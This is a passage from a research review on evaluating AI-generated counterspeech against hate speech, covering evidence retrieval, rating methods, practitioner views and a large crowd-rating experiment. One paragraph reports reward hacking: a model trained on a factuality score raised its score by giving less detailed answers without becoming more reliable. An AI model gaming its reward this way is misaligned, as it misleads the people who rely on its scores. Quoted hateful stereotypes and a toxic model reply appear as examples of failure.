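A system can look up evidence first and write the reply from it, instead of checking the reply afterwards. Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini were among the first to do this for counterspeech. Their system searched for evidence and gave the model the five most relevant sentences along with the hateful message. Three experts from the charity Stop Hate UK rated replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table gives the ratings for replies to anti-Muslim messages. To test the writing separately from the search, the models in this comparison were given sentences that a counterspeech expert had used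 in writing a reply. XNLG is another language model tested in the study.

| Model | Suitable as an answer | Informative | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without evidence | 2.67 | 2.16 | 4.10 |
| GPT-2 with evidence | 3.02 | 2.35 | 4.33 |
| XNLG with evidence | 1.43 | 3.88 | 2.12 |

Giving GPT-2 evidence improved its replies a little. XNLG mostly copied the sentences it was given, which made its replies the most informative and the least suitable. None of the three questions was about whether a reply was true. Chung and colleagues recommended adding a step that checks the text against the evidence, and later researchers built such checks.

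Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *F2RL*, made the check part of the training. Their system first writes several counter-claims and votes for the best one. It then searches Wikipedia for evidence supporting that claim and writes a reply, and a reward teaches it to write better ones. The part of the reward for factuality breaks the reply into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (most newcomers, hold, jobs). For each triplet t and each piece of evidence e, a model estimates the probability that e entails t, and the reward is the average:

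factuality = (1 / (N_E × N_T)) × the sum of P(e entails t) over all pairs

N_E is the number of pieces of evidence and N_T the number of triplets. Suppose A has two pieces of evidence, one for a claim about jobs and one for a claim about taxes. Each supports its own claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The average is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.5, although both claims have good support. An irrelevant third document would lower the score further. Averaging only the highest probability for each claim would give 0.9, which is closer to what a human fact-checker would conclude.

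Such scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes using a score of this kind, FActScore, directly as a training reward. FActScore measures how many of a text's claims a source supports. The model learned to raise its score without becoming more reliable, for example by giving less detailed answers. In counterspeech, this reward would favour replies like C, which avoids false claims by making no factual claims.

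In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation*, Anik, Song and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines evidence from a live web search with a fixed collection of material from bodies such as the World Health Organization. One model summarises the evidence, another writes the reply and a third edits it for clarity and respect. They tested the system on 1,161 Reddit posts about COVID-19, flu and HIV. People had identified 330 of these posts as misinformation, and a classifier with an F1 score of 0.76 had identified the other 831. The system scored higher on politeness, relevance, informativeness and factual accuracy than versions that used only one kind of evidence or none.

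Two details weaken the case somewhat. Anik and colleagues argue that the two kinds of evidence complement each other because the BLEU score between them is only 0.0052. But two paraphrases of the same fact can also score close to 0, so the low score shows different wording, not necessarily different content. Their accuracy score comes from a language model that compares each reply with the evidence the system gathered. This favors a system that writes from that evidence over one that never saw it, even if their replies are equally true.

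Health misinformation is also an easier case than most hate speech. Medical authorities publish clear statements about vaccines, while a message such as "Islam is a disease" contains no factual claim that a statistic could correct.

### True replies and faithful replies

Most of these scores measure faithfulness to a source rather than truth. In their 2023 survey, Chung and colleagues define faithfulness as consistency with the source a system has received, and urge researchers to report both faithfulness and factuality. A reply can have one without the other. Suppose that 60% of immigrants in a country had jobs in 2019 and only 45% have them now. If the system finds the 2019 report, reply A is faithful to its source but false today. In a neighbouring country where 60% have jobs now, reply A is true, but if the system found only an article on the history of immigration, nothing in its source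 supports the reply.

Researchers define "factuality" and "faithfulness" differently, so their scores are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues define factuality as the probability that the retrieved evidence entails the reply, which matches the 2023 survey's definition of faithfulness. Their own faithfulness score also measures whether the reply rebuts the hateful message and stays consistent with the chosen counter-claim. They illustrate the difference with two replies to the stereotype that Jews are greedy. One uses an invented figure, that Jews donate 100 billion dollars a year. The other gives correct facts about early Jewish settlements in America, which don't answer the stereotype. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025), human raters scored "factuality" from 1 to 3 based on how informative a reply was.

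Scores that check a reply against the evidence its system retrieved also can't be computed for systems that retrieve none. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* compares three search methods with a model that does no searching, but it has entailment scores only for the three. Scoring all four would require gathering evidence independently for every reply.

Wang and colleagues' system selects an argument and then searches for support, so it is unlikely to find sources that contradict its claim. In the example with the two employment figures, it would probably find the 68% and miss the 35%. The reply would then be faithful and literally true, but misleading in a thread about recent refugees. Checking the claim against independent evidence, including evidence against it, would also reduce this bias.

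A reply with sound evidence can still fail in ways that a fact check misses. Wang and colleagues' example of a good answer correctly cites a Jewish charity network that distributes more than $3 billion a year. But it opens with "Not all Jews are not cheap", which literally means that some Jews are cheap. An entailment test would pass the charity figure, and only a careful reader or a separate check for adequacy would catch the error in the opening sentence.

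## What human raters, practitioners and targeted groups say

A careful reader can notice when a reply concedes a bigot's premise, which an entailment test would miss. But readers disagree with one another, and the question a researcher asks them may not be the one the researcher cares about. Ratings therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and how the question is worded.

### Who does the rating

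Some researchers pay crowd workers through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Others train a few annotators, often students, and the training can take two to four weeks according to Bonaldi and colleagues. People who answer hate speech as a job or a cause rarely take part. In 26 of the 74 studies that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed, the researchers themselves or other academics annotated or evaluated the counterspeech. Dinkar and colleagues classed only ten studies as letting affected or experienced people take part in the design, and six of those just consulted them.

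The word "expert" can mislead, because some studies use it for NGO staff and others for translators or people with training in computer science or linguistics.

Crowd workers can reasonably judge whether a bystander would find reply A ("most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes") convincing, and may judge this better than an activist who has agreed with A for years. An activist is probably the better judge of whether a reply could put the target in danger.

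### What the work does to raters

People who rate counterspeech have to read the hate speech it answers. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a study of toxic text from language models, asked annotators every few hours whether the work harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. Counting each person's worst answer, 30.2% said "much more" and 32.1% said "a bit more", while 26.4% saw no difference and 11.3% found the work less harmful. These percentages therefore reflect annotators' bad days more than their typical experience.

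*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier work on how annotators are affected by frequent exposure to hate speech. It instead cited studies of people who experience hate speech, which link constant exposure to low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma. Bonaldi and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of the research, limiting the work to three hours a day, taking regular breaks, and holding meetings that can reveal distress.

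These precautions limit how many replies one person can rate. Exposure may also make the people whom the messages attack more likely to drop out, and the remaining raters would then know less about what a reply means to its target. This is a guess, but a researcher could check it by recording who leaves.

### Rating, choosing and editing

Raters using a Likert scale each decide for themselves what a 4 means. Asking which of two replies is better avoids that problem, and asking professionals to correct a reply avoids scores altogether. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) used all three methods in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*.

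In one study, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote 324 replies to hateful claims that also contained misinformation. It wrote in the style of a fact-checker, an NGO worker or a mixture of the two. Twelve NGO workers and eleven fact-checkers then edited the replies and left about 40% unchanged. NGO workers changed 73% of the replies in their own style, while fact-checkers changed 45% of those in theirs. Editing shows exactly what a professional objects to, but it took 44 hours in total, or about eight minutes per reply.

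Six volunteers then compared heavily edited replies with the originals. In 99 comparisons, they judged the edited version better at following the guidelines 68 times, better at giving precise and complete information 64 times, and more natural 63 times. However, two volunteers who judged the same pair made the same choice only 57% of the time (kappa 0.21), so the comparisons showed an overall preference but were unreliable for any one pair. The volunteers said the two versions were often very similar.

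Finally, 37 crowd workers rated the edited replies on four questions, as if they were bystanders. The table gives the average scores, and higher is better.

| Style | Challenges the false claim | Challenges the stereotype | Discourages others from agreeing | Promotes empathy for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGO worker | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
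| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

The fact-checker and NGO styles average nearly the same score over the four questions (2.69 and 2.76), but they do well on different ones. A single question about overall quality might have missed most of this.

Agreement was again low (kappa 0.25, Spearman's rho 0.38). Martone and colleagues suspected that people used the scale differently, so they merged the answers into "good" and "not good". Kappa rose only to 0.29, so most of the disagreement was probably about the replies themselves.

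### Whom a persuasiveness question is about

Cima and colleagues measured persuasiveness with two questions, one about whether the original commenter would return to the conversation civilly and one about the tone of the thread. Lin and colleagues showed people a human reply and one from GPT-4, then asked them to imagine they had sent the offensive comment and pick the reply that "can better convince you". Martone and colleagues asked whether a reply would discourage others from agreeing with the original comment.

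These questions can give different results for the same reply. One example is the warning "your employer can read this" as an answer to M ("immigrants never work and only take benefits"). A rater may doubt that M's author would come back civilly and may expect the thread to get angrier. But the same rater, imagining having written M, might think of their own boss and delete M. The rater would not expect the warning to discourage bystanders from agreeing with M.

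It is hard to judge a reply by putting yourself in the author's place, because someone who would never write M has to imagine believing it, and will probably imagine an author about as open to argument as they are. In Lin and colleagues' study, 77.4% of evaluators chose the GPT-4 reply. The GPT-4 replies were more than twice as long as the human ones and less often hostile, so many evaluators may have preferred a patient explanation to an insult. Their choices also don't show whether either reply would have convinced anyone.

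Martone and colleagues conclude that the mixed style reduces agreement with the hateful claim, but their crowd workers only judged how well a reply discouraged agreement. Nobody measured agreement before and after reading. Recruiting raters who half believe the claim would help, since they could at least report their own reactions.

### A comparison of three systems in 2023

Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2023), in *What Makes Good Counterspeech?*, asked separately about a reply's quality, its likely effect and the rater's own preference. This was three years before the same team tested its strategy classifiers. The systems are now outdated:

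- GPT-2 with templates. The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 6,346 hateful posts, each paired with a plain statement of what it implied. For a new post, the model named the group under attack and the implied claim, and these filled the gaps in one of 20 templates, such as "Please don't say [claim]".
- GPT-3 with the same templates, but without extra training.
- ChatGPT, as of May 2023, which wrote freely in fewer than 40 words.

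The researchers chose 60 tweets that 15 other people had rated as hateful, with 15 tweets each about racism, immigration, Islam and Jews. The 29 participants saw mock screenshots of every tweet with each of the three replies, which gave 1,740 participant-tweet pairs.

| Question | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it understand the hate speaker correctly? (yes) | 59.4% | 76.0% | 72.8% |
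| Does it mention the correct target? (yes) | 84.1% | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Can it make the targets feel better? (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| Can it help other users empathise? (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| Which response do you prefer? | 16.8% | 35.1% | 40.9% |

In the remaining 7.3% of cases, participants preferred none of the replies. Zheng and colleagues concluded that quality, meaning the first two questions, predicted people's preferences and that perceived effectiveness, meaning the next two, did not. They based this on a regression of the form

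log(odds that the preferred reply is ChatGPT's and not GPT-2's) = b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄

Q₁ to Q₄ are the answers to the first four questions. The estimates were statistically significant for the two quality questions (0.61 and −1.65) but not for the two effectiveness questions (0.24 and 0.14). In the same comparison for GPT-3, only the estimate for the question about the target was significant, at 1.08.

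The −1.65 coefficient is odd, because people surely don't dislike replies that get the target right. It means that if a participant said the preferred reply mentioned the correct target, the odds that ChatGPT had written it fell to about a fifth (e^−1.65 ≈ 0.19). The coefficient is probably negative because the regression used only the ratings of the reply each participant had chosen, and ChatGPT often left the target out. The regression therefore shows how ChatGPT's chosen replies differed from GPT-2's. To find out what makes people prefer a reply, one would have to compare the ratings of the chosen reply with those of the two rejected ones.

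The averages in the table count against the claim that preferences follow quality and not perceived effectiveness. The three systems rank in the same order on preference as on both effectiveness questions, while ChatGPT, the most preferred, is the worst at mentioning the target. Three systems are too few to settle the question, though.

In one example, the quality questions also failed to reveal a mistake. A tweet complained that the English Defence League, a far-right group, had attacked Muslims but spared Black people. GPT-3's reply called this "hate speech directed at EDL", as if the far-right group were the victim. Yet 65% of participants said the reply understood the speaker, more than for either of the other two replies, and 62% said it named the correct target. The mistake did show in the effectiveness questions, where the reply scored lowest of the three (2.79 and 2.69). A question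 about adequacy would probably have revealed it too.

The fifteen participants who explained their choices tended to want direct replies that addressed what the tweet said, and disliked broad statements. Some thought all three replies were too soft for an extremely hateful tweet, or wanted its author banned, which they could not express on a 1-to-5 scale.

### Scoring replies by theories of argument

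In *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025), annotators checked replies for features linked to effective speech in theories of argument and persuasion, from Aristotle's onwards, rather than predicting the replies' effect. They annotated 3,847 English pairs from CONAN, the dataset of replies by NGO workers, and 367 pairs from Twitter. The table gives the annotators' agreement on the CONAN pairs in two rounds of annotation, and the average scores.

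| Dimension | Requirement for the top score | Scale | Agreement, round 1 and round 2 | Average, CONAN | Average, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Clear, logical and directly about the hateful topic | 1–3 | 0.29, 0.75 | 2.72 | 1.96 |
| Evidence | More than one piece of supporting information | 1–3 | 0.27, 0.73 | 1.47 | 1.07 |
| Rebuttal | Several rebuttals of specific parts of the message | 1–3 | 0.21, 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
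| Fairness | Respectful, with no swearing or personal attacks | 1–3 | 0.63, 0.79 | 2.95 | 2.35 |
| Emotional appeal | Language that evokes any emotion | 0–1 | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Audience adaptation | Tone and complexity match the hateful message | 0–1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Reply A would score well on fairness and rebuttal, since it answers both of M's claims. The joke "my surgeon will be surprised to hear it" and reply C ("please be kind to everyone") would both get the lowest score for evidence, though reply C would get full marks for fairness.

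Three doctoral students annotated 50 pairs from each dataset, discussed their disagreements, revised the guidelines and annotated again. Agreement rose sharply, partly because the revised rules are easy to apply. Counting pieces of evidence is simpler than judging persuasiveness. But the students may also have learned one another's habits, so a new group might agree less. One of the three then labelled the whole dataset.

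Damo and colleagues averaged the six dimensions and found the NGO workers' replies more effective than the Twitter users' (1.62 against 1.34). The dimensions use two different scales, so emotional appeal can add at most 1 point while evidence can add up to 3. More of each feature also always counts as better, although Benesch and colleagues think that facts seldom persuade a committed author. Damo and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether high-scoring replies change anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

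They also trained BERT classifiers to predict the six scores. The best one, which learned how the dimensions depend on each other, reached an average F1 of 0.96 on the combined data, but only 0.66 when trained on CONAN and tested on the Twitter replies. Even the 0.66 is inflated, because nearly every reply in the data got a 1 for audience adaptation, so a program that always answered "1" would do as well on that dimension. The other five dimensions averaged about 0.60, and fairness reached only 0.38. CONAN makes up 91% of the combined data, so the 0.96 mostly reflects how well the classifier reproduces one student's labels on NGO workers' replies to anti-Muslim messages.

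### What charities asked for

Dinkar and colleagues also held focus groups with five British charities that work against online gender-based violence, in a project that lasted close to two years. One of the groups consisted of young survivors. The participants looked at real abusive posts and discussed how to respond. They paid far more attention than NLP researchers do to the situation around a post, and wanted to know several things before anyone wrote a reply:

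- How old is the post? A reply to an old one can bring it new attention.
- How many people have seen it? The answer helps to decide whether a reply is worth the risk to the counterspeaker's own safety.
- How many followers does the author have? Participants from two charities would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following. With a young person in danger of radicalisation, they would take a kinder tone, for example by asking how the author would feel if the target were their sister.
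- Does the author know the target? In small communities, abusers often do, and they spread lies or private images to isolate her.
- What kind of abuse is it? When many accounts attack one person at once, Dinkar and colleagues suggest that the number of supportive replies may matter more than their quality.

Researchers seldom record the context of a reply. About 43% of the reviewed studies did not mention which group the hate speech targeted, and Dinkar and colleagues knew of no dataset that records whether a reply addresses the author, the target or the bystanders. A rater who sees only the message and the reply can give the reply a 5 for relevance without knowing that the message is three years old and that almost nobody has seen it.

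The usual lists of counterspeech qualities leave out the target's safety, which can't be judged from the reply alone. Protecting the target may even require silence, and some charities strictly forbid engaging with perpetrators. Others thought one reply could serve several aims, such as shutting down the perpetrator, pointing the target to support and educating bystanders.

Practitioners don't all agree, either. The NGO guidelines that Martone and colleagues used call for a polite tone and warn against words such as "fascist", while two of the charities would shame influential abusers. Standards also differ by profession. The fact-checkers' code requires neutral language, so one fact-checker in the same study deleted a sentence about recognising immigrants' contributions to society that an NGO worker might well have kept.

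The young survivors all wanted generated replies to be clearly labelled as generated. They agreed that a bot should not have a female persona, because people might then ignore it, but disagreed about whether it should be male or neutral. The project covered five charities and one kind of abuse, and it did not test whether the charities' advice works.

### What people who write counterspeech value

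The activists whom Mun and colleagues interviewed mostly described counterspeech as a moral duty. They also found small effects rewarding, such as changing one person's mind or helping someone upset by the comments. By that standard, a reply can succeed even if M's author never reads it, as long as an immigrant reading the thread feels less alone. Counterspeakers also benefit from this solidarity. One interviewee valued the support of strangers around the world and the feeling that "I'm not the only one who thinks this".

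They also cared about who takes responsibility for a reply. One activist said that an automated response "loses all credibility" once people find out. A survey respondent said an AI tool would offer "plausible deniability", since they could blame it if something went wrong. Raters can't judge this accountability from the text alone, because a reply can read the same whether or not the person posting it would defend it.

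Ordinary users were less attached to writing replies themselves. Some wanted a tool to do everything, while the activists wanted to control what they posted. The most popular idea was a bot that posts relevant facts, which 66% liked. This fits the users' own habits, as correcting misinformation was their most common tactic (70%). Trying to shame the author came second (36%), although guides for counterspeakers discourage insults. Because 83% of respondents were white and 85% were heterosexual, the survey is weak evidence of how the groups under attack see these replies.

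Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested a tool that asks for the user's own ideas and then offers three drafts to edit. Ten people each answered three hateful messages alone, then again with the tool. About a week later, they rated one another's replies. The replies written with the tool scored higher on all five questions, including persuasiveness, with the biggest gain in empathy. They took longer to write, an average of 3.88 minutes compared with 2.52. Since everyone used the tool second, practice may explain some of the gain.

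Some interview participants had wanted to express legitimate anger, but the tool steered them towards empathy. Its instructions to the model ranked the default guidelines above the user's own text. A reply with a higher empathy score may therefore contain less of what the writer wanted to say, and a rater who sees only the finished reply cannot tell.

### Whether targeted groups prefer different replies

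Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018), in *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, offer early evidence that the best strategy depends on the group under attack. They collected comments on hateful YouTube videos targeting Jews, Black people or LGBT people. Two students labelled each comment as counterspeech or not, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high (kappa 0.80), presumably because judging whether a comment opposes a video is much easier than judging how good the comment is. The 6,898 counterspeech comments received 3.0 likes on average, compared with 1.7 for the others.

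The strategies that got the most likes differed across the three sets of videos. Denunciations and warnings of consequences did best under videos attacking Black people. Under videos attacking Jews, the most liked comments were those in which the writer claimed a shared identity, such as a Christian telling a Christian preacher that his message was unacceptable. Humour and pointing out hypocrisy did best under videos attacking LGBT people.

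Mathew and colleagues read likes as endorsement by the community, but anyone who watched a video could like a comment, including people outside these groups. The videos also differed in content. Many of the popular warnings said that the person in the video could be sued, which suits a video of police violence better than one of a sermon. The pattern may therefore reflect what suits each kind of video as much as what Black, Jewish or LGBT people want. To learn what they want, researchers would have to ask enough people in each group to see how much its members disagree.

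### What opinions about replies can't show

Opinions are weak evidence about what other people will do. Zheng and colleagues asked participants whether a reply could make the targets feel better, but did not recruit those participants from the targeted groups. Activists know more, but they hear from people who apologise for their posts and seldom learn about those who leave in silence and post worse things elsewhere. The widespread belief that replying has no impact is also only an opinion.

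Comfort and solidarity are different because they consist in how people feel. If immigrants who read the thread say that A made them feel less alone, that is the best evidence that it did.

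## A large experiment that set indicators against human raters

Martone and colleagues had 37 crowd workers rate their replies, while Cima and colleagues recruited 4,797. Cima and colleagues had already scored the same replies with indicators, so they could compare those scores with the human ratings. They tested whether contextualised counterspeech is more persuasive than generic counterspeech, which a model writes from the toxic message alone. The earlier paper by Cima reports the same experiment, but the 2026 paper adds an analysis of how the replies failed and makes more cautious claims about the benefits of context.

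### Toxic comments and 36 ways of answering them

The toxic comments came from five Reddit communities that discuss American politics. Two lean right (r/conservatives and r/the_donald, which Reddit banned in 2020), two lean left (r/progressive and r/aoc, which is about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez), and r/politics is mixed. Cima and colleagues kept 292 comments that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective and had at least two earlier messages above them in the thread. They then dropped those whose authors had fewer than 20 comments, which was too little information to personalise a reply. That left 128 comments, 85 of them from r/politics.

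Many of these comments are crude rather than hateful. Perspective's more specific scores are highest for obscenity, followed by insults and sexually explicit language. One comment reads "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha." The experiment therefore mostly tests replies to swearing and insults, not to attacks on a group like message M ("immigrants never work and only take benefits"), although the prompt told the model that every comment was hate speech.

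LLaMA2-13B wrote the replies. The prompt asked it to act as a moderator and write a brief, respectful response. The 36 configurations differ in what else the model received. Some added information to the prompt:

- Conversation: up to two earlier messages from the thread.
- History: ten earlier comments by the author.
- Summary: a description of the author's style and interests, which the model wrote from twenty earlier comments.

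Others fine-tuned the model first, on one or more of three datasets:

- Counter-narratives: 500 pairs of hateful messages and replies from MT-CONAN.
- Interventions: 2,974 toxic Reddit comments with replies that people wrote to them.
- Reddit talk: about 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from the five communities.

Each configuration answered each comment once, which produced 4,608 replies.

### How seven configurations reached the raters

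That was too many replies for people to rate, so Cima and colleagues used the indicators as a filter. They ranked the 36 configurations on seven indicators: relevance, diversity, readability, toxicity, adaptation, and two scores for personalisation, one for shared words and one for similar grammar and style.

They then merged the seven rankings into one by looking for the order with the smallest total footrule distance from all of them. The footrule distance between two rankings is the number of places each item moves from one to the other, added up over all items. For example, if three indicators rank configurations X, Y and Z as XYZ, YXZ and XZY, the order XYZ has distances of 0, 2 and 2 from these rankings. Its total of 4 is smaller than that of any other order. With 36 configurations, there are too many orders to check them all, so a program has to search for a good one. *RankAggreg,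 an R package for weighted rank aggregation* (Pihur, Datta and Datta, 2009) provides two search methods.

Cima and colleagues took the best and worst configurations in the merged ranking from each of three kinds: those that adapt replies to the community or conversation, those that personalise them to the author, and those that do both. They added the unmodified model with no extra information as a baseline. The table gives some of the indicator scores. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher is better for the rest.

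| Configuration | Place in the merged ranking | Relevance | Diversity | Readability | Adaptation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (baseline) | – | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.58 | – | 0.05 |
| Unmodified, conversation | worst that only adapts | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Unmodified, conversation and history | worst that does both | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Tuned on counter-narratives and Reddit talk | best that only adapts | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
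| Tuned on interventions, history | worst that only personalises | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Tuned on counter-narratives and interventions, history | best that only personalises | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Tuned on counter-narratives and Reddit talk, conversation and history | best that does both | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

For each of the seven configurations, they picked the 20 replies whose indicator scores were closest to the configuration's average, which gave 140 fairly typical replies.

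The raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $0.70 each. Each rater scored 14 replies, covering all seven configurations. One group of 2,444 saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the name of the community, the previous message in the thread and a summary of the author's habits. Both groups scored the statements about relevance, adequacy, truthfulness, artificiality and persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the group with context also scored whether the reply was personalised or generic.

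For the two persuasiveness statements, raters guessed whether the author would come back civilly and whether the conversation would become civil again. Hong and colleagues had used classifiers to estimate these outcomes. Cima and colleagues did not measure what any author did after reading a reply, so their scores are for perceived persuasiveness.

### What the raters preferred

Without context, the raters scored the unmodified model given the conversation and history significantly higher than the baseline on adequacy and on bringing the author back civilly. Its scores for relevance, truthfulness and effect on the conversation were also higher, but not significantly. The model given only the conversation did about as well as the baseline.

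The raters with context also gave these two configurations the highest scores overall, but this time the model given only the conversation was significantly better than the baseline at bringing the author back. Replies written with both the conversation and the history scored much better than the baseline for fitting the context. Most of the other gains were not significant.

Extra information in the prompt therefore seems to help a little. The effect went in the same direction in both groups, but a different configuration produced the significant gain in persuasiveness in each. The replies with conversation and history were longer than the baseline's (74 tokens on average against 56), and some raters may have liked longer replies. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not model variation between raters and variation between replies together, so a small difference may partly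 reflect which 20 replies represented each configuration.

The evidence against fine-tuning is stronger. Both groups of raters scored all four fine-tuned configurations significantly worse than the baseline on everything except artificiality. The fine-tuned configurations seemed more human than the baseline, but the difference was smaller when raters saw the context.

Raters who saw the context gave every configuration, including the baseline, higher scores on everything except adequacy and truthfulness. The earlier paper by Cima describes artificiality as the only exception, but the 2026 paper does not. The baseline received no contextual information, so better use of context can't explain its gain. Cima and colleagues suggest that people who see the conversation understand the comment and the reply better. They also think the question about personalised and generic replies may have hinted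 at what they hoped to find. The weakest configurations gained the most, so the gaps between configurations narrowed.

### Raters who hardly agreed

Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.002 to 0.008 across the seven questions and averaged 0.004. For comparison, the crowd workers in the study by Martone and colleagues had a kappa of 0.25, which is already low. Two raters gave the same reply the same score 29% of the time, which is roughly what chance produces when most answers fall in the middle and upper part of the scale. For example, if raters ignored the reply and chose the scores 1 to 5 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, two of them would match 27.5% of the time.

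Averages can still carry information, because about 244 people rated each reply in the group without context. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of k raters is if a single rater has reliability α:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α = 0.004 and k = 244, the result is about 0.49, which is the correlation we would expect between the original averages and those from another 244 people rating the same replies. A configuration's average is more stable because it covers 20 replies and thousands of ratings. The experiment could therefore detect small differences between configurations even though one person's score barely predicts another's.

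Cima and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that a reply's effectiveness may depend on the reader's expectations and background. Careless answering could also explain much of the disagreement. The researchers excluded people who finished too fast, failed a control question or gave the same answer throughout, but a careless worker can pass all three checks. Random answers shrink the differences between configurations, so the fine-tuned replies may be worse than the ratings suggest.

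Older raters gave slightly lower persuasiveness scores. The correlation between age and score was about −0.2 for both statements, so age accounts for roughly 4% of the variation.

### What was wrong with the fine-tuned replies

In the 2026 paper, Cima and colleagues checked the replies for three kinds of failure. A toxic reply scores above 0.5 on Perspective. A broken reply is shorter than ten tokens, is cut off, or copies at least eight words in a row from the comment. A reply with no act of moderation neither addresses the comment's author as "you" with an instruction, nor appeals to a norm, nor opens with a command. The table uses all 128 replies from each configuration.

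| Configuration | Toxic | Broken | No act of moderation | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (baseline) | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
| Unmodified, conversation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| Unmodified, conversation and history | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| Tuned on counter-narratives and Reddit talk | 13.3% | 26.6% | 80.5% | 19 |
| Tuned on interventions, history | 5.5% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 12 |
| Tuned on counter-narratives and interventions, history | 3.1% | 19.5% | 65.6% | 14 |
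| Tuned on counter-narratives and Reddit talk, conversation and history | 8.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% | 17 |

The configuration with the 90.6% failure rate was the best of its kind in the merged indicator ranking. Its replies are short, which raises readability. They differ from one another, which raises diversity, and from the baseline's replies, which raises adaptation. More than nine in ten are not toxic, and most are fluent. But no indicator measures whether a reply objects to anything. One of the replies answered a comment about the slogan "red tide" with "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

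A toxicity filter would catch the worst replies, such as one that joked about killing children because they would grow up to vote for Democrats, but it would let through the much larger number that are harmless and useless.

The 90.6% shows only how rarely the replies sound like a moderator's. Reply A ("most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes") would fail, while reply C ("please be kind to everyone") would pass because it opens with a command. Cima and colleagues write that the 80–90% of replies without these marks "do not function as counterspeech", which goes too far. The counter-narratives in MT-CONAN argue against a hateful claim without addressing its author, so a model trained on them would fail this test even if its arguments were good.

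Cima and colleagues checked the measure against the ratings. Replies without an act of moderation received lower adequacy scores, with a Cliff's delta of −0.44. If you pick one score from each group at random, the reply without an act of moderation is 44 percentage points more likely to have the lower score than the higher one. But all the replies without one came from fine-tuned models, whose replies were also much shorter and more often broken, so the check can't separate the effect of the missing act from the effects of length and broken text.

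The 2026 paper tests three explanations for why fine-tuning went wrong:

- Too much information. The unmodified model and a fine-tuned one received the same comments, conversations and histories. The unmodified model always included an act of moderation, while the fine-tuned one left it out of 116 replies out of 128. The amount of information was therefore not the cause.
- Imitating the toxic author. Fine-tuning on Reddit talk multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. But the Reddit-tuned models were toxic less often when they also saw the author's history (7.6% against 9.9%), so they probably did not pick up the toxicity from the author. The training data is a likelier source, since 19% of the Reddit pairs were toxic by the same threshold, compared with 5% of the counter-narratives.
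- Learning a different style. Fine-tuning on counter-narratives multiplied the odds of a reply without an act of moderation by 7.3, and adding Reddit talk multiplied them by another 2.1. The interventions had no significant effect. This explanation fits the data best.

The paper reports 6,912 replies for this analysis, but 36 configurations answering 128 comments would produce 4,608. It does not explain the difference, which does not affect the percentages in the table.

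The raters saw many of these failures but not the worst ones. Of the 20 replies from the configuration with the 90.6% failure rate, 85% had no act of moderation. But none of the 140 replies crossed the toxicity threshold, because Cima and colleagues had picked replies with typical indicator scores and toxic replies have unusual ones. The raters' scores for the fine-tuned models are therefore probably too favorable.

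### Formulaic replies and angry replies

Raters preferred replies from the unmodified configurations, but those replies were more alike. Two replies from an unmodified configuration had an average similarity of 0.38, against 0.21 for the fine-tuned ones. Both examples that Cima and colleagues print begin "Hi there! I understand that you may have" and then ask for respect. One of them answers a comment about "that idiot" by asking the commenter not to insult the people of Saskatchewan, which may be a misreading.

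The evidence is mixed on whether raters liked these replies for their moderator's voice, as Cima and colleagues think. Across the seven configurations, use of the imperative had a rank correlation of 0.93 with average adequacy. But within a single configuration, no feature of this kind had a correlation above 0.20 with the ratings. If raters liked the moderator's voice, replies with more of it should also have scored higher within each configuration. Part of the reason they didn't is that the 20 replies were picked for being typical, so they varied little. Length could also explain the differences between configurations, because the unmodified ones averaged 73 tokens and the fine-tuned ones 17.

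The instructions may also have favored replies written in a moderator's voice. They defined counterspeech as a response that challenges harmful content "with the aim to encourage a more respectful and constructive communication". A rater who applies this definition will find a polite request for respect very suitable, while a plain factual rebuttal such as A fits it less obviously.

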